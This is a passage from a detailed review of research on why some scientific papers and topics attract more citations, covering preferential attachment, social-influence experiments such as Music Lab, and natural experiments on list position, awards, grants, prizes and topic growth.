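where λ is its fitness relative to other papers and m is the average number of references per paper, which they set to 30. A paper with λ = 1 can expect about 52 citations, one with λ = 2 about 192, and one with λ = 3 about 573. Cumulative advantage still operates in this model, but it magnifies differences between papers instead of creating them from nothing.

How much an early start matters depends on how widely fitness varies among papers. *First to Market is not Everything* (2007), a mathematical analysis of preferential attachment with fitness, proves that when papers have similar fitness, the early ones keep their advantage, as in Price's model. When fitness varies enough, fitter papers gain citations faster.

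Wang, Song and Barabási define fitness as the community's response to a paper and do not try to measure the paper's intrinsic value. They estimate fitness from the paper's citations, so the model assigns a high fitness to a paper that receives many citations because its topic is growing.

*Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* used the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s to predict a range for each paper's citations 30 years after publication, and 93.5% of the papers fell within their predicted range. Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact"* and got implausible parameters, with enormous prediction errors, for 14.75% of papers. They found that using short-term citations to estimate long-term ones worked better than the model. *Response to Comment on "Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact"* (2014)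 answered that these errors came from overfitting, which standard methods can prevent, and that the model did better than the simple estimate. Neither side's results show whether papers with higher fitness in the model are better papers.

The model also fails when a topic suddenly comes into fashion. Older papers on superconductivity received a burst of citations after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. Citations to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's mathematical work on random networks rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged.

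### Why a skewed distribution does not reveal its cause

Preferential attachment and differences in quality can produce exactly the same power law in citation counts. This is easy to show with a game that Price used to introduce cumulative advantage. *Power-law citation distributions are not scale-free* (2017) recounts that researchers long treated the power law as proof of preferential attachment.

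Take 1,000 equally good papers and give each an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Draw a ball from a paper's urn. If it is red, the paper gains a citation, and you put the ball back with another red one and draw again. If it is black, the paper gets no more citations. The chance of at least n citations is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

About 500 papers will have no citations, and about ten will have 99 or more. All of this inequality comes from luck in the early draws.

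In another model, 1,000 papers have qualities q spread evenly between 0 and 1. At each step, a paper gains a citation with probability q, regardless of how many it already has, and it stops gaining citations the first time it fails to get one. The chance of at least n citations is the average of qⁿ over all the papers, which is 1/(n + 1), as in the previous model. About 500 papers will have none and about ten will have 99 or more, but here the highly cited papers are mostly the better ones.

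Watching the citations arrive one by one doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because in both, a paper with nine citations has a 10 in 11 chance of getting a tenth. In the first case, the earlier citations raised that chance by adding red balls to the urn. In the second, they have no effect on the tenth, but they are good evidence that the paper has a high q.

Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) prove in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* that for any pattern of outcomes over time, there is a model based purely on cumulative advantage that produces it, and another based purely on fixed differences. Mixtures of the two fit equally well in any proportion. Earlier researchers were therefore wrong to conclude that cumulative advantage played little part in scientists' citation records just because the records fitted a model in which each scientist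 has a constant level of ability.

Citation records can still rule out particular versions of either explanation. In the records behind that constant-ability model, each scientist's more and less successful papers came in longer streaks than in any of 10,000 random reorderings, so constant ability and independent luck alone cannot explain the streaks. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) tested a model of cumulative advantage in which a preprint's chance of another citation is proportional to its existing citations raised to some power. That power would have to be about 1.3 for this model alone to explain the inequality among preprints, but the measured value was below 1. A more complicated form of cumulative advantage might still fit.

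Estimates of how much cumulative advantage contributes also depend on the model. *Exploring the dynamics of external and self-citations* (2025) estimates that nearly 70% of citations from other researchers are preferential, but warns against treating this as a property of the scientists cited. Larger datasets would make such estimates more precise, but wouldn't establish the cause. They also wouldn't remove the bias from copying, because errors average out only when authors choose their citations independently.

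Separating the explanations requires information outside the citation record. *Ex-ante measure of patent quality reveals intrinsic fitness for citation-network growth* (Higham, 2019) estimated the fitness of patents from what was known about the inventions when the patents were granted. Fitness, preferential attachment and ageing together determined how citations then accumulated. Later citations cannot affect such a measure, but it might still partly reflect how fashionable a technology already was. Experiments that change popularity alone avoid this problem.

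## Controlled experiments on social influence and judgement

An experimenter can show two groups of people the same item, tell them different things about its popularity, and see whether the groups treat it differently. If this information is assigned at random, differences in quality can't explain the result. Most experiments of this kind have used songs, online comments or petitions, but two large ones have studied researchers judging papers.

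### The Music Lab experiment

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. About a fifth of them, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so the worlds were eight separate histories of the same market, whereas a real market or a research field has only one history.

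They ran the experiment twice with different participants, each time with about 700 people in every world and 1,400 in the independent group. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column, and people in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top.

A song's success was its market share m, meaning its share of all downloads in its world. To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which for S songs is

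G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S).

The measure of inequality is 0 if every song has the same market share and close to 1 if a single song has all the downloads. To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the difference between a song's market shares in two worlds and averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another has a difference of four percentage points. Some differences would arise by chance even if nobody influenced anyone, so they also randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves.

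In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's success was harder to predict. Both effects were larger in experiment 2. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger social signal, but people may also click on whatever is at the top of a list. A search page that sorts papers by citations would also combine a social signal with the effect of list position. The share of female participants rose from 36% in experiment 1 to 74% in experiment 2, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

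A song's market share in the independent group measures its appeal to people who couldn't see what others had chosen. More appealing songs did better on average in the eight worlds. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling appeal varied most in rank. If the same is true of papers, imitation will rarely make a terrible paper famous, but it may largely decide which of many decent papers become well known.

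These markets were small, with about 830 downloads per world in experiment 1, or 17 per song, so a few early downloads could change the ranking. However, inequality had levelled off by the end, so more participants would probably not have changed the result much. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and far more products to choose from. A later run with quite different participants gave similar results.

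### False popularity

Salganik and Watts then tested whether false popularity could last. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants, they let a real ranking form and then inverted it in some worlds, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. From then on, they added participants' real downloads to the altered counts.

For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real. The very best songs eventually recovered, so the market did not settle into the inverted order. But popularity matched appeal less closely than it would have without the inversion, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because many tried the supposed hits first and then left. The false rankings therefore harmed listeners as well as the bands that lost their places.

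Whether the better option recovers depends on how many people ignore the ranking. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how some people can choose the best option despite its low popularity, making it more popular and encouraging others to choose it. Suppose that people who judge for themselves choose the better of two songs 70% of the time, and that the worse song is ahead. If 20% of people choose whichever song is ahead, 56% of newcomers still choose the better song (70% of the remaining 80%), and it eventually takes the lead. If 40% do, only 42% of newcomers choose the better song, and it stays behind.

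### Cascades with a right answer

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, asked participants a question with a right answer, unlike the choice of which song to download. The experimenters chose one of two urns without revealing which. Each participant in turn drew a ball from it privately, then announced which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. Participants heard the earlier predictions but did not see the earlier draws.

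The urns held different mixes of balls, so each draw gave a private clue, like the pilot experiments in the cascade model. If the first two predictions matched, the next person should have made the same prediction whatever ball they drew. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds where they could, and several other laboratories have reproduced the result.

So people do sometimes follow others for the reason the model gives. The experiment made this easy because participants knew exactly how reliable everyone's evidence was, whereas a researcher who sees colleagues move to a new topic has to guess how carefully they looked into it. People may also follow a crowd without a good reason, and *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) found that they still did so when interacting with bots.

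### Random votes, donations and signatures

Researchers have also intervened on real websites, where people don't know they are in an experiment. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave some new comments on a news site an artificial up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, on a site similar to Reddit that the researchers could not name.

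The single up-vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25%. The down-vote did no lasting harm. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review of such research, explains that it attracted more down-votes but even more up-votes. An artificial vote in either direction encouraged more people to vote, and users generally preferred to vote up, so they corrected unfair criticism but not unearned praise. Papers have no public down-votes for sympathetic readers to cancel out, so a good but uncited paper is less likely to get this kind of help.

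The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues gave randomly chosen people an early success on four websites. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, identifies the sites as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a University College London press release, gives some of the results. The researchers donated to 100 of 200 new, unfunded Kickstarter projects. Of the projects they supported, 70% attracted later donations, compared with 39% of the others. On Change.org, 66% of the petitions they signed gained at least one more signature, compared with 52% of the rest.

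Larger gifts added little. Healy reports that projects with four initial donors did not do significantly better than projects with one. In Price's original model of citations, by contrast, a paper with four citations gains new ones two and a half times as fast as a paper with one. The first donation may matter mainly because it shows that somebody has taken the project seriously. If the same is true of papers, going from no citations to a few would matter more than Price's model implies, and going from many to very many would matter less.

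In these experiments, researchers chose at random who received help, but early supporters in real life may be good judges of quality. National Geographic noted in its report on the study that if people give early advantages on merit, later success may amplify small but real differences in quality. The same could be true of a paper's first citations.

The petition result was weaker than the percentages suggest. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) report that the petitions with 12 added signatures gained an average of 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for the others. This difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.079), so the researchers ran a larger experiment with 400 petitions of their own, all about economic inequality in American states. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported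 it.

Van de Rijt and colleagues compared petitions that started with 5 signatures to petitions that started with 59. Those starting with 5 gained an average of 0.47 more signatures, and those starting with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was statistically significant but tiny, with about 150 initial signatures needed to produce one more. This analysis excluded everyone who had signed more than one petition, including one person who had signed 321 of the 400. With the repeat signers included, the difference was not significant.

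The added signatures were too few to get a petition onto the site's list of popular petitions, so this experiment measured only how people respond to seeing the signature count. In experiment 2 of the Music Lab, popular songs also moved up the page, so they may have benefited partly from being easier to find. Early papers on a crowded topic are also easier to find, because many later papers cite them.

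### Who speaks first in a review discussion

Reviewers at machine learning conferences discuss each paper after writing their reviews, and the first person to speak might sway the others. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested this at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), using 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and whose reviewers had given different scores.

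For 755 of these papers, chosen at random, the experimenters asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They contacted both reviewers for every paper because asking only one would have changed who took part in the discussion as well as who started it. The reviewer asked to start had two days to do so before the discussion opened to everyone else. The reviewers and area chairs did not know about the experiment.

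The requests had a large effect on who spoke first. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group of papers and 9% in the second. The reviewers who opened discussions had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

ICML accepted 21% of the papers whose discussion opened positively and 25% of those whose discussion opened negatively. If reviewers followed the first speaker, it should have accepted a larger share of the papers with a positive opening. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.122), and the 95% confidence interval runs from eight percentage points lower to one point higher for positive openings, so any benefit from a positive opening is probably very small. Average scores rose by 0.01 in both groups.

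Earlier experiments had found that the first proposal in a group discussion predicted the group's decision better than its members' prior opinions did. But in two of the main experiments, people chose whether to speak first, and those who did may have been more assertive. Stelmakh and colleagues largely removed this problem by choosing whom to ask to speak first.

The reviewers still influenced each other. Those who opened a discussion positively lowered their scores by an average of 0.10, and those who opened one negatively raised theirs by 0.20. The spread of scores shrank by about a fifth in both groups. Closer agreement doesn't mean that the final scores were more accurate. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion made the members of each pair agree more with each other, but not with reviewers in other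 pairs.

The result applies only to the order of speaking. The ICML reviewers could read one another's reviews during the discussion stage, so they may have learned little from the opening message. Seeing other people's judgments may matter much more, and Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial that found this had a strong effect on experts. The ICML experiment also could not detect a bias that reviewers already shared. If all of a paper's reviewers had been too generous because they liked its topic, changing who spoke first would have made no difference.

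### Citation counts and the perceived quality of papers

A published paper's citation count is as visible as the download counts in the Music Lab. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about papers they had cited. Respondents rated these papers against others in the field, with 50 meaning a typical paper. A random 15% of the forms showed a paper's true citation count and its rank among papers from the same field and year before asking for the rating.

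Seeing this information lowered the ratings of papers in the bottom half of the citation ranking by about three to five points for overall quality, novelty, generalisability and significance. Ratings of papers in the top half barely rose. These effects are modest, at 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations, but the survey may underestimate them because the respondents had already cited the papers and many probably had a rough idea of the papers' popularity.

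The effect depended on what people were judging. Respondents rated the significance of papers in the top half 4.5 points higher than that of papers in the bottom half when they didn't see citation counts, and 8.5 points higher when they did. For validity, the gap was 3.1 points without the counts and 4.1 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that validity may be easier to judge because fields have shared standards for it. Another possibility, which they find less encouraging, is that researchers think citation counts have little to do with validity, in which case being valid may not increase a paper's citations very much.

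This could harm good papers on small or slow-growing topics. The survey ranked papers within their field, and a field contains topics of very different sizes and growth rates. A paper with few potential citers would often rank low however good it was, and people who saw the rank would probably think the paper less significant. Topic growth could therefore affect both how many researchers cite a paper and how they judge it.

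Teplitskiy and colleagues also asked authors how much each paper they cited had influenced them. In 54% of cases, the influence was minor at most. The estimated chance of a major influence was 6.2% for a paper with one citation and 15.6% for a paper with 1,000. Authors had also found highly cited papers earlier in their projects, more often through colleagues or talks, and knew their contents better. So the additional citations of highly cited papers don't seem to be mostly perfunctory.

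Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that a high citation count makes people expect a good paper and read it more carefully, which gives it more influence. Their experiment supports only part of this argument. It randomized who saw the counts, but not which papers were highly cited or how carefully people read them, and seeing the counts did not measurably change how much influence authors reported. Better papers could attract both more citations and closer reading. Because the experimental effects were modest, the researchers suspect that differences in quality are still the main reason highly cited papers have more influence.

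### From songs to papers

Choosing which papers to read is probably the part of research most like the Music Lab. The typical participant listened to only one of the 48 songs, although a song takes just a few minutes. Papers can take hours to read and there are far more of them, so researchers have even more reason to let popularity guide their choice. A reviewer assigned a paper has less need for this shortcut.

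Researchers can also check arguments. If a famous proof contains an error, a reader who finds it can show it to everyone else, and they don't have to weigh that reader's opinion against the paper's reputation. This is like showing everyone the contents of the urn in the urn experiment. But somebody has to read the proof closely to find the error. No such check can settle whether a problem is important, so social influence should affect judgments of importance more than judgments of correctness, as the results for significance and validity suggest.

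Expertise helps because people with better evidence of their own make better choices and have less reason to copy others. But researchers also have careers to protect, and they can expect more citations if they join a growing topic. Music Lab participants gained nothing by downloading a song that would later be popular. The experiments leave out this career motive, so they may underestimate how strongly popularity attracts researchers to a topic.

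These experiments changed what people knew about individual songs, comments, projects or papers, or who spoke first about a paper. None randomly varied the popularity of a topic. A conference could test the effect of topic popularity more directly by giving reviewers the same paper and telling a random half of them how quickly submissions on its topic were growing. Reviewers who follow the topic would already know this, so the test would work best with those from neighbouring areas.

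## Natural experiments on attention, awards and prizes in science

Papers sometimes gain or lose attention for reasons unrelated to their content. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) describe a 1991 study which found that scientific papers covered by a newspaper received extra citations. Journalists might have picked papers that scientists would have cited anyway, but a strike made it possible to test this. The strike stopped the newspaper's distribution for a while, and an archive preserved the stories that would have appeared. The papers in those stories did not get the same boost, so publicity probably caused at least some of the extra citations.

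Social scientists call an event like this a natural experiment. It changes how many people notice a paper, or what they think of its author, without changing the paper itself. Unlike the experiments with songs and petitions, these studies follow real scientists for years. But the researchers do not control which papers get the attention, so they have to show that those papers were otherwise similar to the rest.

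### Position in a list

arXiv, where physicists and others post preprints, announces new papers every weekday. In the early 2000s it listed them roughly in the order authors submitted them after a 4 p.m. deadline. Each entry included the full abstract, so readers had to scroll to see more than the first two. The order was visible only that day, because the website's archive and search pages did not preserve it.

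Haque and Ginsparg studied 23,165 astrophysics papers that appeared in arXiv's daily lists of new papers from 2002 to 2004, when the average list had about 30 papers, and counted their citations in 2008. The median number of citations was 83% higher for papers at the top of a list than for those lower down.

Many authors aimed for first place. Authors submitted five times as many papers in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the first half hour. These early papers had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers submitted after the first half hour. Authors apparently have a good idea of which of their papers will be cited often, although about 10% of the early papers in first place had at most one citation.

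Other papers reached the top by accident, for instance because nobody had submitted just after the deadline. Their median citation count was 44% higher than that of papers lower down. In two areas of high energy physics, the accidental advantage was 38% and 71%, compared with 50% and 100% for all papers in first place. A single day at the top of a list seems to have produced these gains, which amount to only three to five citations for a typical paper in each area.

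These placements may not have been completely random. A late submission is most likely to come first on a quiet day, when it also has fewer competitors. In high energy physics, Haque and Ginsparg treated everyone who submitted more than 20 minutes after the deadline as indifferent to position, though a few of them may have been aiming for the top. But *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that papers near the end of the list in the same two areas gained almost as many readers and citations as those near the top. Few authors would aim for the end of a list, so self-promotion is a less likely explanation for that gain.

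Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a list of new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until 2015, the order depended on when staff finished checking each paper, which authors could not predict, so the list served as a natural experiment on attention. The employee who compiled it had never received a request about placement, and papers by highly cited authors were no more likely to come first. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) estimate that the first paper received about 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations than it would have received elsewhere in the list. The citation estimate is imprecise, so the true effect could be close to zero or above 50%.

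Readers at universities favoured the first paper in the NBER's list almost as much as other subscribers did, so expertise did not prevent this. The last paper also received more views and downloads, but no clear gain in citations. Feenberg and colleagues think that busy readers skim the list and notice the papers in its most prominent positions. The NBER began randomising the order in September 2015. Giving each subscriber a different order would spread the advantage across all the papers, whereas a single random order would only change which papers benefit.

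Extra readers do not always lead to extra citations. Haque and Ginsparg mention an experiment that made randomly chosen articles in 11 journals free to read. People downloaded these articles more often but had not cited them more a year later. Perhaps many of the additional readers did not write papers, whereas arXiv's daily lists reach researchers who might soon cite what they read. Papers on a fashionable topic have many such researchers among their readers.

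### Hidden author names

As Merton argued, an author's reputation can also attract attention to a paper, but famous scientists may get more attention because they do better work. Simcoe and Waguespack (2011), in *Status, Quality, and Attention*, separated these two explanations at the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers and computer scientists develop technical standards for the internet. Proposals there sometimes listed "et al." in place of some authors' names, more or less at random.

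Simcoe and Waguespack compared the effect of hiding a high-status author's name with that of hiding a low-status author's, because hiding any name might affect a proposal's chances. They found that names could explain up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors. Names made no difference to proposals that had already passed a screening and received more scrutiny than usual.

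In an earlier version of the study, Waguespack, Simcoe and Fleming (2008) asked whether people simply like high status or use it as a shortcut to find important ideas. The result for screened proposals fits the shortcut explanation better, because people who simply liked famous authors would presumably still prefer them after reading the proposals closely.

### Papers written before an award

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, studied scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research in the United States. The appointment brings prestige and a large research budget, which could improve the scientists' later work, so Azoulay and colleagues focused on papers the scientists had published before their appointment.

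They paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. The two papers in each pair appeared in the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and were cited at nearly the same rate until the year before the appointment.

The appointment had only a small effect. Citations to the new investigators' papers rose slightly in the following year, then the advantage faded. The gain came mainly from papers published in the year before the appointment, which received about 24 extra citations over ten years, while the comparison papers received 68 on average. Papers that were two or more years old at the appointment gained little or nothing. MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* reports the published study's figure of a 12% average increase and quotes Azoulay as saying the effect is not "overwhelming".

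The effect looks larger in a less careful comparison. When Azoulay and colleagues compared papers written after the appointment, matching the scientists' records but not the journals, the investigators' papers had about ten more citations each. Comparing only papers from the same journal removed more than a third of the yearly difference. Status might still explain some of the part removed, because famous scientists may find it easier to publish in leading journals.

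Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a natural experiment in the strict sense, because the award committee chose the winners. That choice is a particular problem for papers from the year before the appointment. Their short citation history makes a good match hard to find, and the committee may have chosen the winners because of them. If the committee recognised work that was about to become influential, those papers would have gained citations even without the award.

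Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the extra citations did not come from the elite scientists who typically serve on the committee, so the increase is unlikely to be simply committee members citing papers they had read for the competition. The finding does not rule out that the committee could predict which papers would do well.

Azoulay and colleagues prefer the explanation that people rely on an author's reputation when they are unsure how good a paper is. This would explain why older papers gained so little, since readers had already formed an opinion of them. Among papers from the year before the appointment, the effect was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. Papers on newer subjects, identified by how recently their keywords had come into use, also gained more, at about 2.3 citations a year. Papers on older subjects gained 0.8, which could be due to chance. Well-known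 researchers who move to a new topic may therefore have an advantage there beyond the quality of their papers.

### Just above and just below a funding line

A grant cut-off can serve as a natural experiment. The main Dutch programme for young scientists ranks applicants by their review scores and funds those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below it have nearly equal scores, but only those above receive an early-career grant of €250,000. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, followed recent PhDs on both sides of the cut-off.

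Of those who had narrowly won, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who had narrowly lost. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in funding, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years after the competition (28% compared with 19%).

One reason is that only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. Among applicants, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners were successful. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant. Fewer applications therefore account for about a third of the gap. This assumes that the losers who did not apply would have done as well as those who did, which may be too generous.

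The grant did not noticeably increase the winners' publications or citations, so later reviewers were probably not rewarding better results. They may have been impressed by the first grant itself. Bol and colleagues also point out that winners may have used the time and money to write better proposals.

### Why the effects differ in size

An award from a famous institute barely changed how often people cited older papers. However, hiding a name at the Internet Engineering Task Force could make a large difference, and narrowly winning a Dutch grant more than doubled the chance of winning another. The judges were answering different questions, since reviewers of personal grants have to assess the applicant and are often told to consider past achievements. Researchers deciding whether to cite a paper can look at the paper itself.

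Reputation also matters less when people have already examined the work, as with the older biomedical papers and the screened internet proposals. The Howard Hughes scientists were already well known, and Azoulay and colleagues compared them with other prizewinners. Papers that less-cited investigators published the year before their appointment gained about 2.9 citations a year, while those by more-cited investigators gained only about 0.3. The Dutch applicants had only recently finished their PhDs, so a single success could change their reputation much more. Winning also gave them money and a reason to keep applying, neither of which can improve an already published paper.

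### Prizes and the growth of topics

A prize can draw attention to a topic as well as to its winner, but it was unclear whether this would attract more researchers. Zuckerman, who had interviewed Nobel laureates, noted that a prize might make a topic look promising or suggest that its best work was already done.

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They counted a topic as prizewinning if a winner had published at least ten papers on it. A single award could therefore count for several topics, including some the committee did not have in mind. They compared each of 11,539 prizewinning topics with five other topics in the same discipline that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years.

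The prizewinning topics began to grow faster than the comparison topics in the year after the prize. Ten years after the prize, they had 39.8% more papers a year and 32.6% more citations than the comparison topics. They also attracted 37% more newcomers, about half of whom were publishing for the first time, and 47% more of the most cited scientists in the discipline.

Citations per capita, however, were only 7.75% higher, so the topics received many more citations mainly because they had become larger. A developer that rewarded an AI system for a topic's total citations would therefore see a much larger effect than one that rewarded it for citations to a typical paper.

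Existing papers on a prizewinning topic may lose citations. *Status Spillovers* (Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, 2017) found that after scientists were appointed Howard Hughes investigators, papers closely related to their work received substantially fewer citations on average than comparison papers, apparently because attention shifted to the winners. In new fields, these related papers received more. Both findings are compatible with the growth that Jin and colleagues found, because newcomers can add many papers to a topic while citing the winner instead of the winner's former rivals.

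### Did committees choose topics that were about to grow?

Authors who rushed to get their papers to the top of the arXiv list were good at predicting which of their papers would be cited. Prize committees may be equally good at predicting which topics will grow, in which case the topics might have grown just as much without the prizes.

Jin and colleagues found that, for ten years before the prize, the two groups of topics did not differ measurably in papers, citations, newcomers, continuing researchers, highly cited scientists, or the citations of their leading scientists. The comparison topics did not suddenly speed up or slow down in the year of the prize. Funding did not seem to explain the growth either. In a subset of 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the prizewinning topics had no more NIH funding than the others before the prize, and this funding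 stayed about the same afterwards.

These checks show that committees were not simply choosing topics that had already started to grow faster. But committee members know things that publication records do not contain, such as which laboratories have promising unpublished results. A breakthrough could also lead to both a prize and a rush of new papers. The growth would then begin around the time of the prize even if nobody paid attention to it.

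Prizewinning topics grew most when the winner had started working on them recently. Uzzi told Physics World (*Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*) that a prize for recent research gives people a sense that a boom is coming. That expectation could cause the boom by drawing in researchers who want citations. But recent work is also more likely to contain a breakthrough that would have attracted people anyway. Prize money is somewhat better evidence of a prize's own effect, because founders usually set the amount before anyone knows which topics will win. Topics with a cash prize grew more, but the difference in citation growth was only about 2%.

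About 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their comparison topics. Jin and colleagues describe the relationship between prizes and topic growth as a correlation and say that firmer conclusions may need new data or a natural experiment. Researchers could use committees' shortlists to compare topics that narrowly won a prize with topics that narrowly missed one, as Bol and colleagues did with grant applicants.

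## Citation records across fields: do growing topics get more citations?

Suppose that every paper on a topic cites 20 papers from the year before, all on the same topic. Papers then average 20 citations if the topic is steady and 40 if it doubles. In general, the average number of citations per paper is

C = r × g,

where r is the number of references per paper and g is the topic growth ratio from one year to the next. This is an accounting identity, meaning that it follows from the way we count. Every reference that one paper makes is a citation that another receives, however good or bad the papers are.

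The average number of citations per paper depends on how much the topic grows after the papers appear. The topic's size cancels out, because a larger topic divides its citations among more papers. If a topic doubles and then stops growing, papers from the year it doubled average 20 citations. If it instead shrinks by half after doubling, they average 10.

A topic's size can still seem to matter, because a topic that is large now must have grown, and its early papers had a first-mover advantage. According to *Scientometrics* (2014), citation counts favour papers published near the start of large research areas that are still active.

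Real papers also cite older work and other topics. Althouse, West and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, include this in a similar formula for journals. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years receive in the current year. Across all the journals in a database, the average impact factor is

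α × c × p × v,

where α is the number of articles this year divided by the number in the previous two years, c is the number of references per article, p is the share of references to articles from the previous two years, and v is the share of those that go to journals in the database.

In a steady field, α is 0.5. *Comparing journals from different fields of Science and Social Science* (2013) calculates that it is 0.538 for a field growing by 5% a year and 0.654 for one growing by 20%. For a topic that doubles every year, it would be 1.33, or 2.7 times the steady-field value.

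Althouse and colleagues found that growth explained only 4.5% of the variation in impact factors between fields, while the share of references going to journals in the database explained 46%. This is consistent with the identity, because most fields grow slowly, while a single topic can double in a year.

They also tested, in a preliminary analysis, whether reference lists get longer when there are more articles to cite, and found no evidence of this. In Olszewski's model, popular topics have an advantage only if their papers have longer reference lists. The result therefore counts somewhat against that model, although the analysis covered the scientific literature as a whole and not individual topics.

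### Topics that grew after 2015

Sjögårde and Didegah tested whether growth has this effect. They sorted about 30 million publications into about 118,000 topics, one per paper, using an algorithm that groups papers with many citations between them. For eight disciplines, they then counted the citations that articles and reviews from 2015 had received by March 2021. They dropped topics with 15 or fewer papers in either of the three-year periods used for the growth ratio, because such small numbers fluctuate too much. This left about 94,000 papers on about 4,500 topics.

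Many papers receive few citations or none, which can distort an ordinary regression, so the analysis had two parts. One estimated the odds that a paper would receive more than three citations. The other used only papers with more than three citations and estimated the effect of growth at different points in the citation range. Both parts controlled for the journal's impact factor, the number of authors and the number of references.

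| Discipline | Average citations | Average growth ratio | Odds of more than three citations, per increase of 1 in growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology and cognitive neuroscience | 19.4 | 1.1 | × 3.0 |
| Infectious disease and microbiology | 17.2 | 1.2 | × 1.9 |
| Chemistry and chemical engineering | 46.2 | 1.6 | × 2.4 |
| Computational science and electronics | 12.0 | 1.4 | × 1.9 |
| Education | 10.9 | 1.2 | × 2.4 |
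| Political science and economics | 9.9 | 1.2 | × 1.7 |
| Plant science | 18.8 | 1.1 | × 2.6 |
| Geology and earth science | 17.6 | 1.2 | × 2.1 |

Tripling the odds would raise a 50% chance to 75%, and multiplying them by 1.7 would raise it to about 63%. But an increase of 1 in the growth ratio is large. It is the difference between a steady topic and one that doubles in three years.

Papers that already had many citations gained the most from topic growth. In chemistry, an increase of 1 in the ratio was associated with about 13 more citations for a paper in the middle of the citation range and about 30 more for a paper near the top.

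The identity gives a rough estimate of how many extra citations to expect from topic growth. Chemistry papers averaged 46.2 citations, and their topics had an average growth ratio of 1.6. If papers cited only their own topics, a steady topic would average about 29 citations per paper, and each increase of 1 in the ratio would add about 29 more. The estimated effect was less than half that increase for a typical paper and matched it only among the most cited papers. The larger number of citing papers could therefore explain the whole advantage, even if papers on growing topics were no better than others.

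Sjögårde and Didegah controlled for journal impact factor, which may have removed part of the effect of topic growth on citations. Impact factor is some indication of the quality of a journal's papers, but growth also raises the impact factors of journals that publish on growing topics. They did not control for authors' reputations or for whether a paper was free to read, and they say that the connection between growing topics' citation advantage and research quality is unknown.

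The way the topics were constructed is also a problem, because the algorithm used citations made up to early 2021. When a 2015 paper attracted many citations, the algorithm probably tended to put the citing papers in the same topic, which would then appear to have grown. Topics averaged only about 21 papers in 2015, so one very successful paper could make a noticeable difference. Sorting papers by their text, or only by citations made before 2016, would avoid this.

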